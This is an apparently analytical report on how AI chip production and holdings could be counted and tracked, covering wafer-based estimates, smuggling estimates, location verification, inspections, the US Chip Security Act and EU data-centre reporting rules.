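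In practice, outsiders don't know the number of wafers either. TSMC reports enough to work out its revenue from 5-nanometre wafers, the family that includes the H100 and Blackwell. In the fourth quarter of 2025 this was $10.08 billion. At $16,000 to $19,000 a wafer, that means between 531,000 and 630,000 wafers, most of which became phone processors and other products. Suppose an analyst believes that between 8% and 12% became AI chips. If the errors are independent, the ratio of the highest to the lowest plausible value at each step combines with the others as follows:

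ln(total ratio) = √(0.17² + 0.41² + 0.05² + 0.53² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.69

The total ratio is therefore about 2.

| Step | Plausible range | Highest ÷ lowest | Share of total variance | What the manufacturer has instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per wafer | $16,000–19,000 | 1.19 | 6% | a count of wafers |
| Share used for AI chips | 8–12% (assumed) | 1.50 | 34% | orders for each product |
| Dies per wafer | 60–63 | 1.05 | under 1% | the layout of the wafer |
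| Die yield | 50–85% | 1.70 | 59% | test results for each die |
| Packaging yield | 95–99% | 1.04 | under 1% | a count of finished packages |

An analyst who knew a particular chip well would use a narrower range of yields, since 50% to 85% covers dies of many sizes. The manufacturer doesn't need to estimate yield to know how many chips it made, because it counts the packages at the end of the production line.

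Epoch AI estimates that AI chips from the four largest American designers used about 10% of TSMC's advanced wafers in 2025. It calculated this share from estimates of how many chips were sold and how many wafers they would have required, so using it to check the sales estimates would be circular.

Outsiders can count chips better at the packaging stage, because the same four designers used about 87% of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the process that joins nearly all high-end AI processors to their memory. TSMC doesn't publish that capacity, but industry reports put it at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, or about 7% either side of the midpoint. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and JP Morgan estimated 192,000. Their estimates for Google's chips in 2025 differed more, at 81,000 and 96,000, although JP Morgan's may include chips that Broadcom made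 for other customers. The agreement between these estimates is some evidence that they are right, but it is weaker evidence than a count from TSMC would be, because analysts may share sources. An outsider would still have to work out which chips filled the capacity and whether TSMC used all of it.

### China

Estimates differ most for Huawei. Epoch AI reports that, for 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips and Bernstein projected 700,000, while the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000. Epoch AI's own estimate is about 800,000, close to SemiAnalysis's because it finds that firm's work the most detailed. It converts this to 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

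That interval looks too narrow. At Epoch AI's own conversion rates, Bernstein's figure would be about 390,000 H100-equivalents, and the Commerce Department's would be at most about 155,000, if every chip were the 910C, Huawei's faster model. Both are below the bottom of the interval. The interval assumes SemiAnalysis's account is right and mostly reflects uncertainty about the details.

Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as Chinese production. Huawei obtained many of its dies from TSMC before the United States tightened its controls, and Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates in *The H20 Problem* that TSMC made over three million advanced dies for Chinese AI efforts. If Huawei packages one of these dies in China, the product could count as Taiwanese,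 Chinese or both, depending on where the law places the point of production.

Cambricon is much smaller than Huawei, and its chips are easier to count because it is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange. Its annual report gives 127,673 units produced in 2025 and 117,436 sold, but these totals combine data-centre processors with cheap chips for small devices. Epoch AI uses the revenue from each business to estimate that about 110,000 of the units sold were data-centre chips. A rule requiring companies to report the number of each model could have made this estimate unnecessary.

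Outsiders see only some of China's chips and computing clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the public data on the clusters as a lower bound because it covers only systems that researchers have verified.

### Adding different chips together

Adding up different AI chips requires a common unit. The H100-equivalent is easy to calculate from the peak speed on a chip's specification sheet, but peak speed doesn't account for memory, the connections between chips or how well software uses the hardware.

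Counting chips in H100-equivalents can understate their usefulness, as Nvidia's H20 shows. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States limited the arithmetic speed of exported chips in October 2023. It has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but a great deal of memory bandwidth, which helps with inference, when a model is answering users. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but argues that an H20 may be more powerful than an H100 for inference. A permit priced in H100-equivalents would encourage chipmakers to design similar chips.

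Different units can also give different growth rates. Epoch AI's index of inference performance accounts for memory and communication between chips. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while capacity measured by arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold.

Even a chip's listed specifications can be unreliable. Epoch AI rates Cambricon's main chip at 512 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but other reports give 345 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Chips usually perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the second figure would imply about 690 trillion 8-bit operations a second, 35% more than Epoch AI's figure. It would be safer for a law to require firms to report the number of chips of each model, along with their tested speed and memory, and for an authority to convert these into computing power afterwards. The authority could then change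 the formula without asking every firm to report again.

### The American foundry rule

The United States already requires some chip factories to report. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, usually called the foundry due-diligence rule. It applies to manufacturers, such as TSMC, that make chips designed by other companies. It was meant to stop Chinese companies, above all Huawei, from obtaining advanced chips through intermediaries. When chips are sold this way, a factory can be wrong about who will use them even if it counts its dies accurately.

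The rule presumes that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains that this closes a gap, since the worldwide licence requirement didn't cover chips that the seller had not designed or marketed for data centres. The rule also created lists of approved designers and packaging companies, which the bureau had vetted and considered unlikely to divert chips. Other designers could qualify as "authorized", a temporary status with more checks.

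These checks include quarterly reports, which began on 31 May 2025. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes the extra checks and reports as applying to exports to authorized designers. Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Administration Regulations for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* describes the duty more broadly, as covering companies that produce controlled data-centre chips. On the narrower reading, the factory reports on the customers that the bureau knows least about. This makes sense for catching smugglers, but a production count would need reports on the few well-known designers that account for most of the chips.

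The bureau issued the measure as an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still taking comments, and corrected its licensing provisions in February 2025. The transition for authorized designers was due to end during 2026. After 13 April of that year, a designer keeps its authorized status for only 180 days after it applies for approval. One that applied on 13 April would lose the status on 10 October unless the bureau had approved it by then. If the timetable has held, the reports in late 2026 should mainly concern recent applicants.

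Another export policy requires a company seeking to export H200s to China to show that the sales won't reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. Both policies give officials a reason to ask for factory data, but neither requires a complete count of the world's AI chips.

### Checking a declared count

A regulator that received such a count would want to compare it with another company's records. TSMC makes most of the dies and does most of the packaging, so agreement between its factory and packaging records would prove little. The memory makers are separate companies, so their sales records would be a better check.

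Suppose a designer declares 1 million B300s, the later version of Nvidia's Blackwell, each with 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. The finished chips contain 288 million gigabytes, but the plant would have used more, because the memory in a failed package is destroyed. At a packaging yield of 99%, it would have used 291 million gigabytes, and at 95%, 303 million. The difference is enough for about 42,000 more chips. A regulator that knew only the usual range of yields could therefore miss a hidden batch of that size, much as nuclear inspectors can miss plutonium missing from a large plant when the amount is within the measurement error. Exact records of failed packages would remove most of this uncertainty, provided that someone checked that the failures were real, since a dishonest plant could report good packages as scrap.

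Outsiders have already used this kind of balance to spot an unusual gap. On Epoch AI's figures, the four big American chip designers did not account for about $2.65 billion of the $7.5 billion world market for high-bandwidth memory in the last quarter of 2024. The gap fell to about $940 million in the next quarter. Such a gap can include unused stock, sales to other customers and errors, but the timing fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before American export controls took effect at the end of December.

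SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone sent China about 7 million memory stacks that month. Huawei's 910B uses four stacks, so the shipment could have supplied 1.75 million chips, roughly four times as many as Epoch AI thinks Huawei produced in all of 2024. With a reserve that large, Huawei could keep making chips for some time without buying more memory, so current memory sales would not reflect that production.

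## Can AI chips be tracked after they are sold?

No official record tracks an AI chip from one owner to the next. The designer knows how many chips it shipped and whom it invoiced, but the first buyer is often a middleman. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the usual routes. Customers buy directly from Nvidia, from server builders such as Dell or Lenovo, or through a few large distributors that sell to many small resellers around the world. Under US law, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know it plans to divert them, though they may not deliberately avoid finding out.

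Ownership can be hard to follow even when no one is hiding it. A company may buy chips through a subsidiary in one country and install them in another. Cloud rental separates owners from users, and leasing can add a finance company that owns chips it never handles. A law has to specify which of these firms must be identified. Even specialists can count a chip twice. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips under both "Oracle" and "Other", an error that had added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to its world total.

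Chips also fail and wear out. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year, which hardly affects the total but gives a dishonest owner a plausible excuse for that many missing chips. Older chips that still work can be worth selling, so retired chips may go into another owner's data centre.

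### Estimates of diverted chips

The smuggling of American-designed chips into China is the best-studied cause of gaps between chip sales and holdings. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that export controls apply to sales and do not verify where chips end up. In recent prosecutions, investigators had to reconstruct the chips' routes from shipping and payment records months or years later.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed in October 2023 that smuggling was still small, with hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, reaching China that year (CNAS 2023). Its next estimate, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), was far higher. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist modelled two routes for that report, one through shell companies that buy from resellers and one through real cloud companies that act as fronts.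 Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended their figures into 2025. The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Isabel Juniewicz.

| Author | Period | Method | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2023 | judgement from scattered reports | none | hundreds to low thousands of chips |
| Grunewald and Fist, CNAS | 2024 | simulation of two smuggling routes | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
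| Zakaria, ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | CNAS estimate carried forward | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Juniewicz, Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | known cases, combined with the size of the resale market | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

Juniewicz estimates the same quantity in two ways. One starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate channels, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. She then guesses what share of all smuggling these cases represent. A share of 80% would put the total at about 350,000, and 10% would put it at 2.8 million. Her median guess is 25%, partly by analogy with how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. After a discount for allegations that may be false and chips that may not have arrived, this method gives a median estimate of 530,000.

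The other method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, which gives a median estimate of 700,000. The two results are close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figures and Juniewicz took her dealer assumptions largely from the same source.

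The top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is more than five times the bottom. The whole range is only about 1.5% to 8% of the world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents, so smuggling has little effect on the world total. But smuggled chips could be anything from a secondary source of China's AI compute to most of it. Present records can therefore support a rough count of the world's chips, but not a limit on how many any one country holds.

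Customs records offer some independent support. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but national trade statistics often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and these figures don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones.

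A similar comparison works for a single firm. One cloud company in Southeast Asia had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's list of equipment at the company's sites included only about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. Still, anyone with the import records and an up-to-date inventory could have spotted the gap.

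### An ownership register

A register would make that comparison routine. Each entry would need the chip's serial number and model, its owner, the site where it is installed, and the date of the last change. The designer would create the entry when the chip leaves the packaging plant. The seller and buyer would both confirm each sale, because a seller acting alone could claim to have sold chips to a company that never received them.

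Several proposals would use export law to track chips after they are sold. CNAS suggests that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could use its existing powers to require a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that sellers apply for a licence that identifies the chips, their recipient and any planned transfers. Officials would also verify that chips reported as broken or obsolete are destroyed, so that nobody can secretly resell them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests storing old chips before destroying them, so that any that escape destruction are already out of date.

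No complete register of AI chips exists. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these record cumulative shipments, not what is at a site today. Foreign data centres in its Validated End User programme must already keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The cost of extending this to everyone would be mostly staff and software, but re-exports between other countries would be difficult to cover without help from their governments. Owners would also need a reason to file, such as a refundable deposit of, say, $1,500 on a $30,000 chip, repaid to the registered owner at $300 a year.

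### Location from signal delay

Location checks use the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it is not in mainland China, which is roughly 2,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away.

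Real networks are slower and less direct than the formula assumes, so a verifier has to allow chips some extra time to respond. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler with an unusually fast private line could exploit this allowance to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. A smuggler could also take control of one of the servers. Placing more servers near high-risk countries would reduce the allowance, and a register would show where each chip is supposed to be.

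Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is more than enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not enough to identify the building or reliably distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

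The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that development would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher server cost is less than $2 a year for each of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia said it had shipped by October 2025. But a chip can respond only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so the check can't detect a diversion from a warehouse or a ship until the chip fails to appear where it should. The check also can't identify who is using the chip.

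Nvidia already offers a form of chip tracking through its Fleet Intelligence software, which has been generally available since May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). A program on the customer's server reads operating data and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. The software works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, with cryptographic proof of identity for the last two. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that Fleet Intelligence uses communication delays to assess location.

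On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install the software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave no start date. It also hasn't disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is under 2% of those 7 million.

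### Inspection

Inspectors can also visit a site and compare serial numbers with the owner's declaration, usually for a random sample. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective, based on judgement rather than tests. A 2026 American indictment alleges that smugglers evaded such checks by using dummy servers with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers in place of machines that had already gone to China. Inspectors therefore need to switch chips on and verify their identity cryptographically.

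Visits are expensive for an agency as small as BIS. CNAS calculates that the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double the agency's yearly enforcement budget. Video inspection costs less, but AI can fake a live feed, so the inspector has to give on-site staff unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which nobody does yet. A smuggler might fly a chip back from China in that time, but would have to do so for every missing chip that was chosen.

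All random checks follow the same arithmetic. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing, one check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a chip that is present. The probability that n checks find at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − f)^n

For a 95% chance of success, n must be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f).

| Share missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
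| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

In a large register, the number of checks needed to detect missing chips depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the register's size. A missing cluster of 100,000 chips would be 1% of a register of 10 million, so about 300 checks would probably reveal that chips were missing.

The formula assumes that inspectors draw chips at random from the whole register, that owners can't prepare for the draw, and that a check always recognises a missing chip. If dummies fool half the checks, the number needed when 1% of chips are missing doubles to about 600. Checking only a few sites to save on travel can weaken the scheme more. Suppose the 10 million chips are registered evenly across 1,000 sites, and ten of those sites are empty. Checking 300 chips drawn from the whole register would mean visiting about 260 sites. Checking 100 chips at each of three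 random sites would have only a 3% chance of reaching an empty one. Return requests and remote checks make it affordable to sample from the whole register.

Bad records would also produce false alarms. If owners replaced 0.45% of their chips in a year without reporting it to the register, 299 checks would have a 74% chance of finding a missing chip even if nobody had smuggled any. Owners would therefore need to report failed chips promptly for the inspections to work.

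Random inspections can't detect chips that were never registered, because inspectors draw the serial numbers they check from the register. If a factory under-reported its output, or a hidden factory made chips that nobody declared, inspectors could still find every registered chip in its place. Only production records can show whether the register is complete.

### Checks on customers

Exporters already collect basic information about their buyers, such as name, address and financial statements. Avellar and Grunewald would require more for high-risk sales, including the ultimate owners, the directors, the planned use and the address of the data centre. Exporters would screen the names against government lists, using commercial software that searches company records for hidden links. Exporters would bear most of the cost.

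Unlike location checks, these checks can stop a sale before it happens. But they depend on the quality of company records, and a cloud company with real customers and a real building will pass. They also don't cover what happens after the sale, when an honest buyer can resell its chips or rent them to someone who could not have bought them. Finding out what a customer does with the chips requires evidence from the training run itself.

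| Remedy | Accuracy | Cost | Main blind spot | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register | only as good as the filings | staff and software | unregistered chips | partial export records only |
| Signal delay | about 20 miles at best | up to $12.5 million a year | chips in storage or transit | in limited use |
| Site visit | high, if inspectors test the chips | high per visit | changes after the visit | in use for selected exports |
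| Video inspection | medium | lower than a visit | faked footage | similar systems in nuclear safeguards |
| Return request | high | shipping, secure storage, trained staff | convincing replicas | proposed |
| Customer checks | medium | falls on exporters | everything after the sale | basic checks routine, stricter ones proposed |

### Objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements then before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, who supports the requirements, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. Nvidia's decision to require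 Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that basic tracking is feasible, but it doesn't show that tracking would stop a determined smuggler.

Opponents also fear that the rules would reduce chipmakers' foreign sales. But three security companies told Congress that reliable verification would speed up export approvals and lead to larger contracts, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report. All three companies develop location technology and would profit from the law. Their argument is still plausible for sales to countries such as Malaysia, where chipmakers may be refused an export licence without tracking.

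The privacy objection is strongest against software like Nvidia's, which sends operating data to the supplier. A cloud company may not want Nvidia, or the American government, to see how busy its chips are. A system that only checked location could avoid most of this problem, since it would need only a signed reply and the time the reply took. Security is a harder problem for a register, because a list of where the world's AI chips are would be useful to thieves and hostile states. Officials could restrict access to the list, but then outsiders couldn't check it for errors.

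### American law at the end of 2026

The Chip Security Act would turn some of these remedies into legal duties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defence bill. The defence bill had not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

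The act would give the Commerce Department one year to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism". Signal-based location checks would qualify, but so would periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. ZDNet Korea notes that the committee's version doesn't force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off and lets the department waive some requirements. Companies would also have to report when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is still in a permitted place.

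In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, quotes the committee's text and finds two weaknesses relevant to random inspection. Audits need only be "periodic", so owners might know when to expect them, which would violate the main assumption behind random inspection. The act also allows, but doesn't require, the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Without that record, inspectors would have no complete list to sample from.

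Most conditions of the January 2026 export rule, by contrast, apply before the chips are exported. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the United States would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Officials now review each application. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that the exporter must protect American supply and have an independent laboratory in the United States test the product. Asianet Newsable's *US Updates License Review For Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that total shipments to China are capped at 50% of the volume made for the United States.

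Once the chips arrive, the rule relies heavily on the buyer, which must have its own procedures for export compliance and for screening customers. The cap requires a count of shipments, which sellers can provide, but not a count of the chips the buyer still has. Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, so there may be few shipments to count.

Customers in countries barred from buying advanced chips can still rent access to chips located elsewhere. Commerce addressed this in a separate rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that serves such customers. Foster wants to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, checked before the chip could connect. This permit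 scheme would cover chips already in use and depend on a register that does not yet exist.

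## What do data-centre operators' own reports show?

Since 2024 the European Union has required the operators of larger data centres to report on each site every year. The EU built the scheme to track energy and water use, so the reports don't include the number of AI chips. But they show what happens when a government asks operators how much capacity they have, and a reporting duty for AI capacity would apply to many of the same companies.

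### Who reports, and what

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) covers data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, which is a low threshold for AI. At 10.2 kilowatts for a server of eight H100s, 500 kilowatts would run 49 servers, or 392 chips. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples would need about 255 times as much power. The regulation would therefore cover a site big enough for frontier training, unless the site served only defence or civil protection, which are exempt.

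Operators report through a national scheme where one exists, and otherwise directly to a European database. They give each site's owner, operator, municipality, opening date, floor area, IT power, energy use, water use, data traffic and server capacity. The Commission and the national government can see each site's figures but must keep them confidential. The public sees only national and EU totals and averages.

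The first reports were due by 15 September 2024, and later ones are due each 15 May for the previous calendar year. A cluster that started up in January 2025 would first appear in a report due in May 2026, 16 months later. If sales of AI computing capacity kept doubling every nine months, they would more than triple in that time.

The regulation defines installed IT power as the total nominal power demand of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms. An operator that can't work this out may instead report the rated load, which is the largest equipment load the site's power and cooling can support. A hall built for 20 megawatts that holds 12 megawatts of servers could therefore be reported as either 12 or 20. Operators must state which measure they used, but a total that mixes the two doesn't accurately measure either installed equipment or site capacity.

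Reported power is also a yearly average, so it can differ from a site's actual power throughout the year. If a site grew from 50 to 100 megawatts at the start of July, its operator would report 75 megawatts.

Energy figures are more reliable because they come from meters. Operators measure total energy where it enters the site, and IT energy at the uninterruptible power supplies, the battery systems that protect servers from power cuts. They must keep a record of the meters and measurement points for at least ten years, so an auditor could later check how they produced a figure.

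### How many sites reported

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) is the main evidence on the first round of reporting. The consultancy EY and two research institutes wrote it, and it doesn't represent the Commission's official position. They counted reports from 770 sites, 35% of the estimated 2,199 data centres in the EU.

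| Country | Estimated data centres | Sites that reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| All 27 member states | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

The assessment counted no sites for Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Estonia had sent figures for three data centres, but as ranges, which the analysts couldn't use.

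The assessment's conclusion misleadingly describes the 35% as a share of "eligible" data centres. The estimated total of 2,199 comes largely from Data Center Map, a directory that operators join voluntarily, and includes sites too small to have to report. The 770 that reported also include small sites, partly because German law requires reports from data centres of 300 kilowatts or more. Only 608 of the 770 were known to exceed 500 kilowatts.

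The true compliance rate depends on how many of Europe's data centres exceed 500 kilowatts, which nobody knows. The 608 reports would mean 61% compliance if there were 1,000 such centres and 34% if there were 1,800. No member state could supply a full count of its data centres, and there is no EU-wide register of operators. Officials could remind the operators they knew about, but they couldn't check the reports against a complete list.

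Some reports due in September 2024 were still arriving in June 2025. According to the assessment, delays in Germany and the Netherlands were to blame, and Ireland struggled to set up its collection system. Coverage may be better in later rounds because operators and governments have had time to learn the system.

An AI regulator would care more about the share of capacity reported than the share of sites. One unreported 200-megawatt campus could hold more than 150,000 H100s, while leaving out a thousand office server rooms would make little difference to a count of AI chips. Only 55 of the reporting sites gave a capacity above 10 megawatts, four of them in Ireland, where the big American cloud companies have large operations. The analysts had no reliable EU-wide count of sites by size, so they couldn't say how many of that size were missing.

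### How good the figures were

The European Commission's assessment found that, of the sites that reported, 93.9% gave a usable figure for IT power and 96.3% for IT energy, both important fields. These percentages don't show whether the figures were correct.

Full-load hours are a better test:

full-load hours = energy used in the year ÷ installed power

Dividing a site's electricity use over a year by the power of its equipment gives its full-load hours, and only 68.7% of results were plausible. For example, a site with 1,000 kilowatts of equipment that used 5 million kilowatt-hours has 5,000 full-load hours. An ordinary year has 8,760 hours, so a higher result means that at least one of the two figures is wrong. A result below 50 means that the site was almost idle, that it had only just opened or that its operator made a mistake.

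The analysts ran similar range checks on power density, PUE (a site's total energy use divided by its IT energy use) and water use. They judged 76.8% of sites reliable overall, which they took to mean consistent figures across all these measures. But a site that fails one check can't pass all of them, so the overall rate could not exceed 68.7% if every check covered the same sites. The assessment also lists 183 sites with doubtful full-load hours but only 151 as doubtful overall. The percentages must cover different groups of sites, or the overall result must be more lenient than its description. In either case, multiplying these rates together would not give a reliable estimate of how much of Europe's capacity the database measures correctly.

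The share of sites that left out their IT power is unclear. It is 6.1% according to the table of valid entries but "a little more than 2%" according to the text, and the breakdown by size leaves 72 of the 770 sites (9.4%) without a category.

A few bad entries appear to have caused much of the error in the reported data. Sites reported an average of 17,075 kilowatts of IT power, but the median was only 1,287. IT energy averaged 15.5 million kilowatt-hours, which is a steady draw of about 1,760 kilowatts, or a tenth of the average reported capacity. The same calculation with the medians gives 48%, a much more believable level of use.

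One site reporting in the wrong unit could explain most of this gap. If the operator of a 10-megawatt site entered its power in watts instead of kilowatts, the figure would be 10 million instead of 10,000. Across roughly 700 sites, this would raise the average by about 14,000 kilowatts. The assessment lists confusion over units as a possible cause of its outliers, but it doesn't trace the average to any particular site.

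The analysts' basic check on IT power would have missed that mistake, because it required only that the number of kilowatts not exceed the number of kilowatt-hours used in the year. A 10-megawatt site that entered its power in watts would appear to have 10 million kilowatts, which would still pass if the site used 50 million kilowatt-hours. Calculating full-load hours would have revealed the error, since 50 million divided by 10 million is only five hours for the year.

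Software could run such checks while the operator is still filling in the form. The EU database had no automatic validation in the first round, although some national systems did, and its developers planned to add warnings for inconsistent entries. Operators also needed clearer instructions. At a workshop in March 2025, 75% of 71 respondents rated reporting as difficult or fairly difficult. The work itself did not take very long. In a separate survey with only about nine usable answers, around 40% of respondents finished in under two hours, and another 40% needed more than eight.

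These are probably mostly honest mistakes, because operators had little to gain from a false figure. Under a permit scheme, each megawatt would cost money, so an operator might enter a plausible number that was too low, and better software would not be enough to prevent this. Nobody independently audited these reports, unlike those in the EU's carbon market.

### What colocation operators don't know

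Colocation sites made up 54% of those that reported. Their operators supply space, power and cooling, while customers install and manage their own servers. The operators can usually report a site's energy use from their own meters, but they may not know how many AI chips are in the racks.

According to the European Commission's assessment, confidentiality clauses in contracts often prevent an operator from passing on customers' data without the customers' consent. A building with many tenants may also have no combined record to pass on. The regulation allows operators to collect figures from customers through an anonymous internal system. For the first two reporting rounds, it also let colocation operators report server and storage capacity for only part of the floor, as long as they estimated how much of the floor the figures covered.

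A rule for AI capacity could avoid this difficulty by requiring chip owners to count their chips, while landlords would still report the power.

The European form includes a measure of server capacity, but it works badly for AI. Operators add up scores from the Server Efficiency Rating Tool (SERT), a standard benchmark for servers. If an operator has no score for a configuration, the regulation lets it use a table of values based on the central processor model. But in an AI server, the GPUs do nearly all the arithmetic. Two servers with the same central processors could get similar scores even if one also had eight H100s. The assessment says the measure was perhaps too vague and could not capture the performance of GPU-based servers.

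The minimum duty covers only servers installed after the regulation took effect in 2024, so operators could leave out many H100s bought in 2023. A count of chips by model would have been easier to report and more useful.

### The rating label

The EU plans to turn the reports into public grades. In July 2026 the Commission published a revised draft of the rules, which Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* summarises. Each site would get one grade from A to G for PUE and another for water use. A PUE of 1.15 or less would earn an A, and a PUE above 1.90 would earn a G. The database would generate the labels automatically each year, with the first due by 15 August 2027.

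The Commission issued its final text on 21 September 2026. Mondaq's *Data Centres* notes that this version adds nuclear energy to the indicators and keeps the August 2027 date. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then had two months to object before the regulation could enter into force. Miljö & Utveckling's *EU-parlamentariker ifrågasätter datacentersekretess* reports that they were still examining it on 10 November, when Spanish MEP Nicolás González Casares called for consumption figures for every site.

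The Commission's text keeps each site's total electricity use confidential. A PUE of 1.2 could belong to a one-megawatt site or a 500-megawatt one, so the public labels won't show how much computing capacity a site has. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) objected to the March draft because it didn't address the efficiency of the IT equipment. A hall of idle servers can still get a good grade if its cooling is efficient.

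The label will give operators a reason to care about small errors. A site that uses 116 gigawatt-hours in total and 100 for its IT equipment has a PUE of 1.16, just short of an A. If its meters overstate IT energy by 1%, its reported PUE falls to 1.149 and it gets an A, the top grade. Linklaters expects the grades to influence green finance and public contracts, so an A could be worth money.

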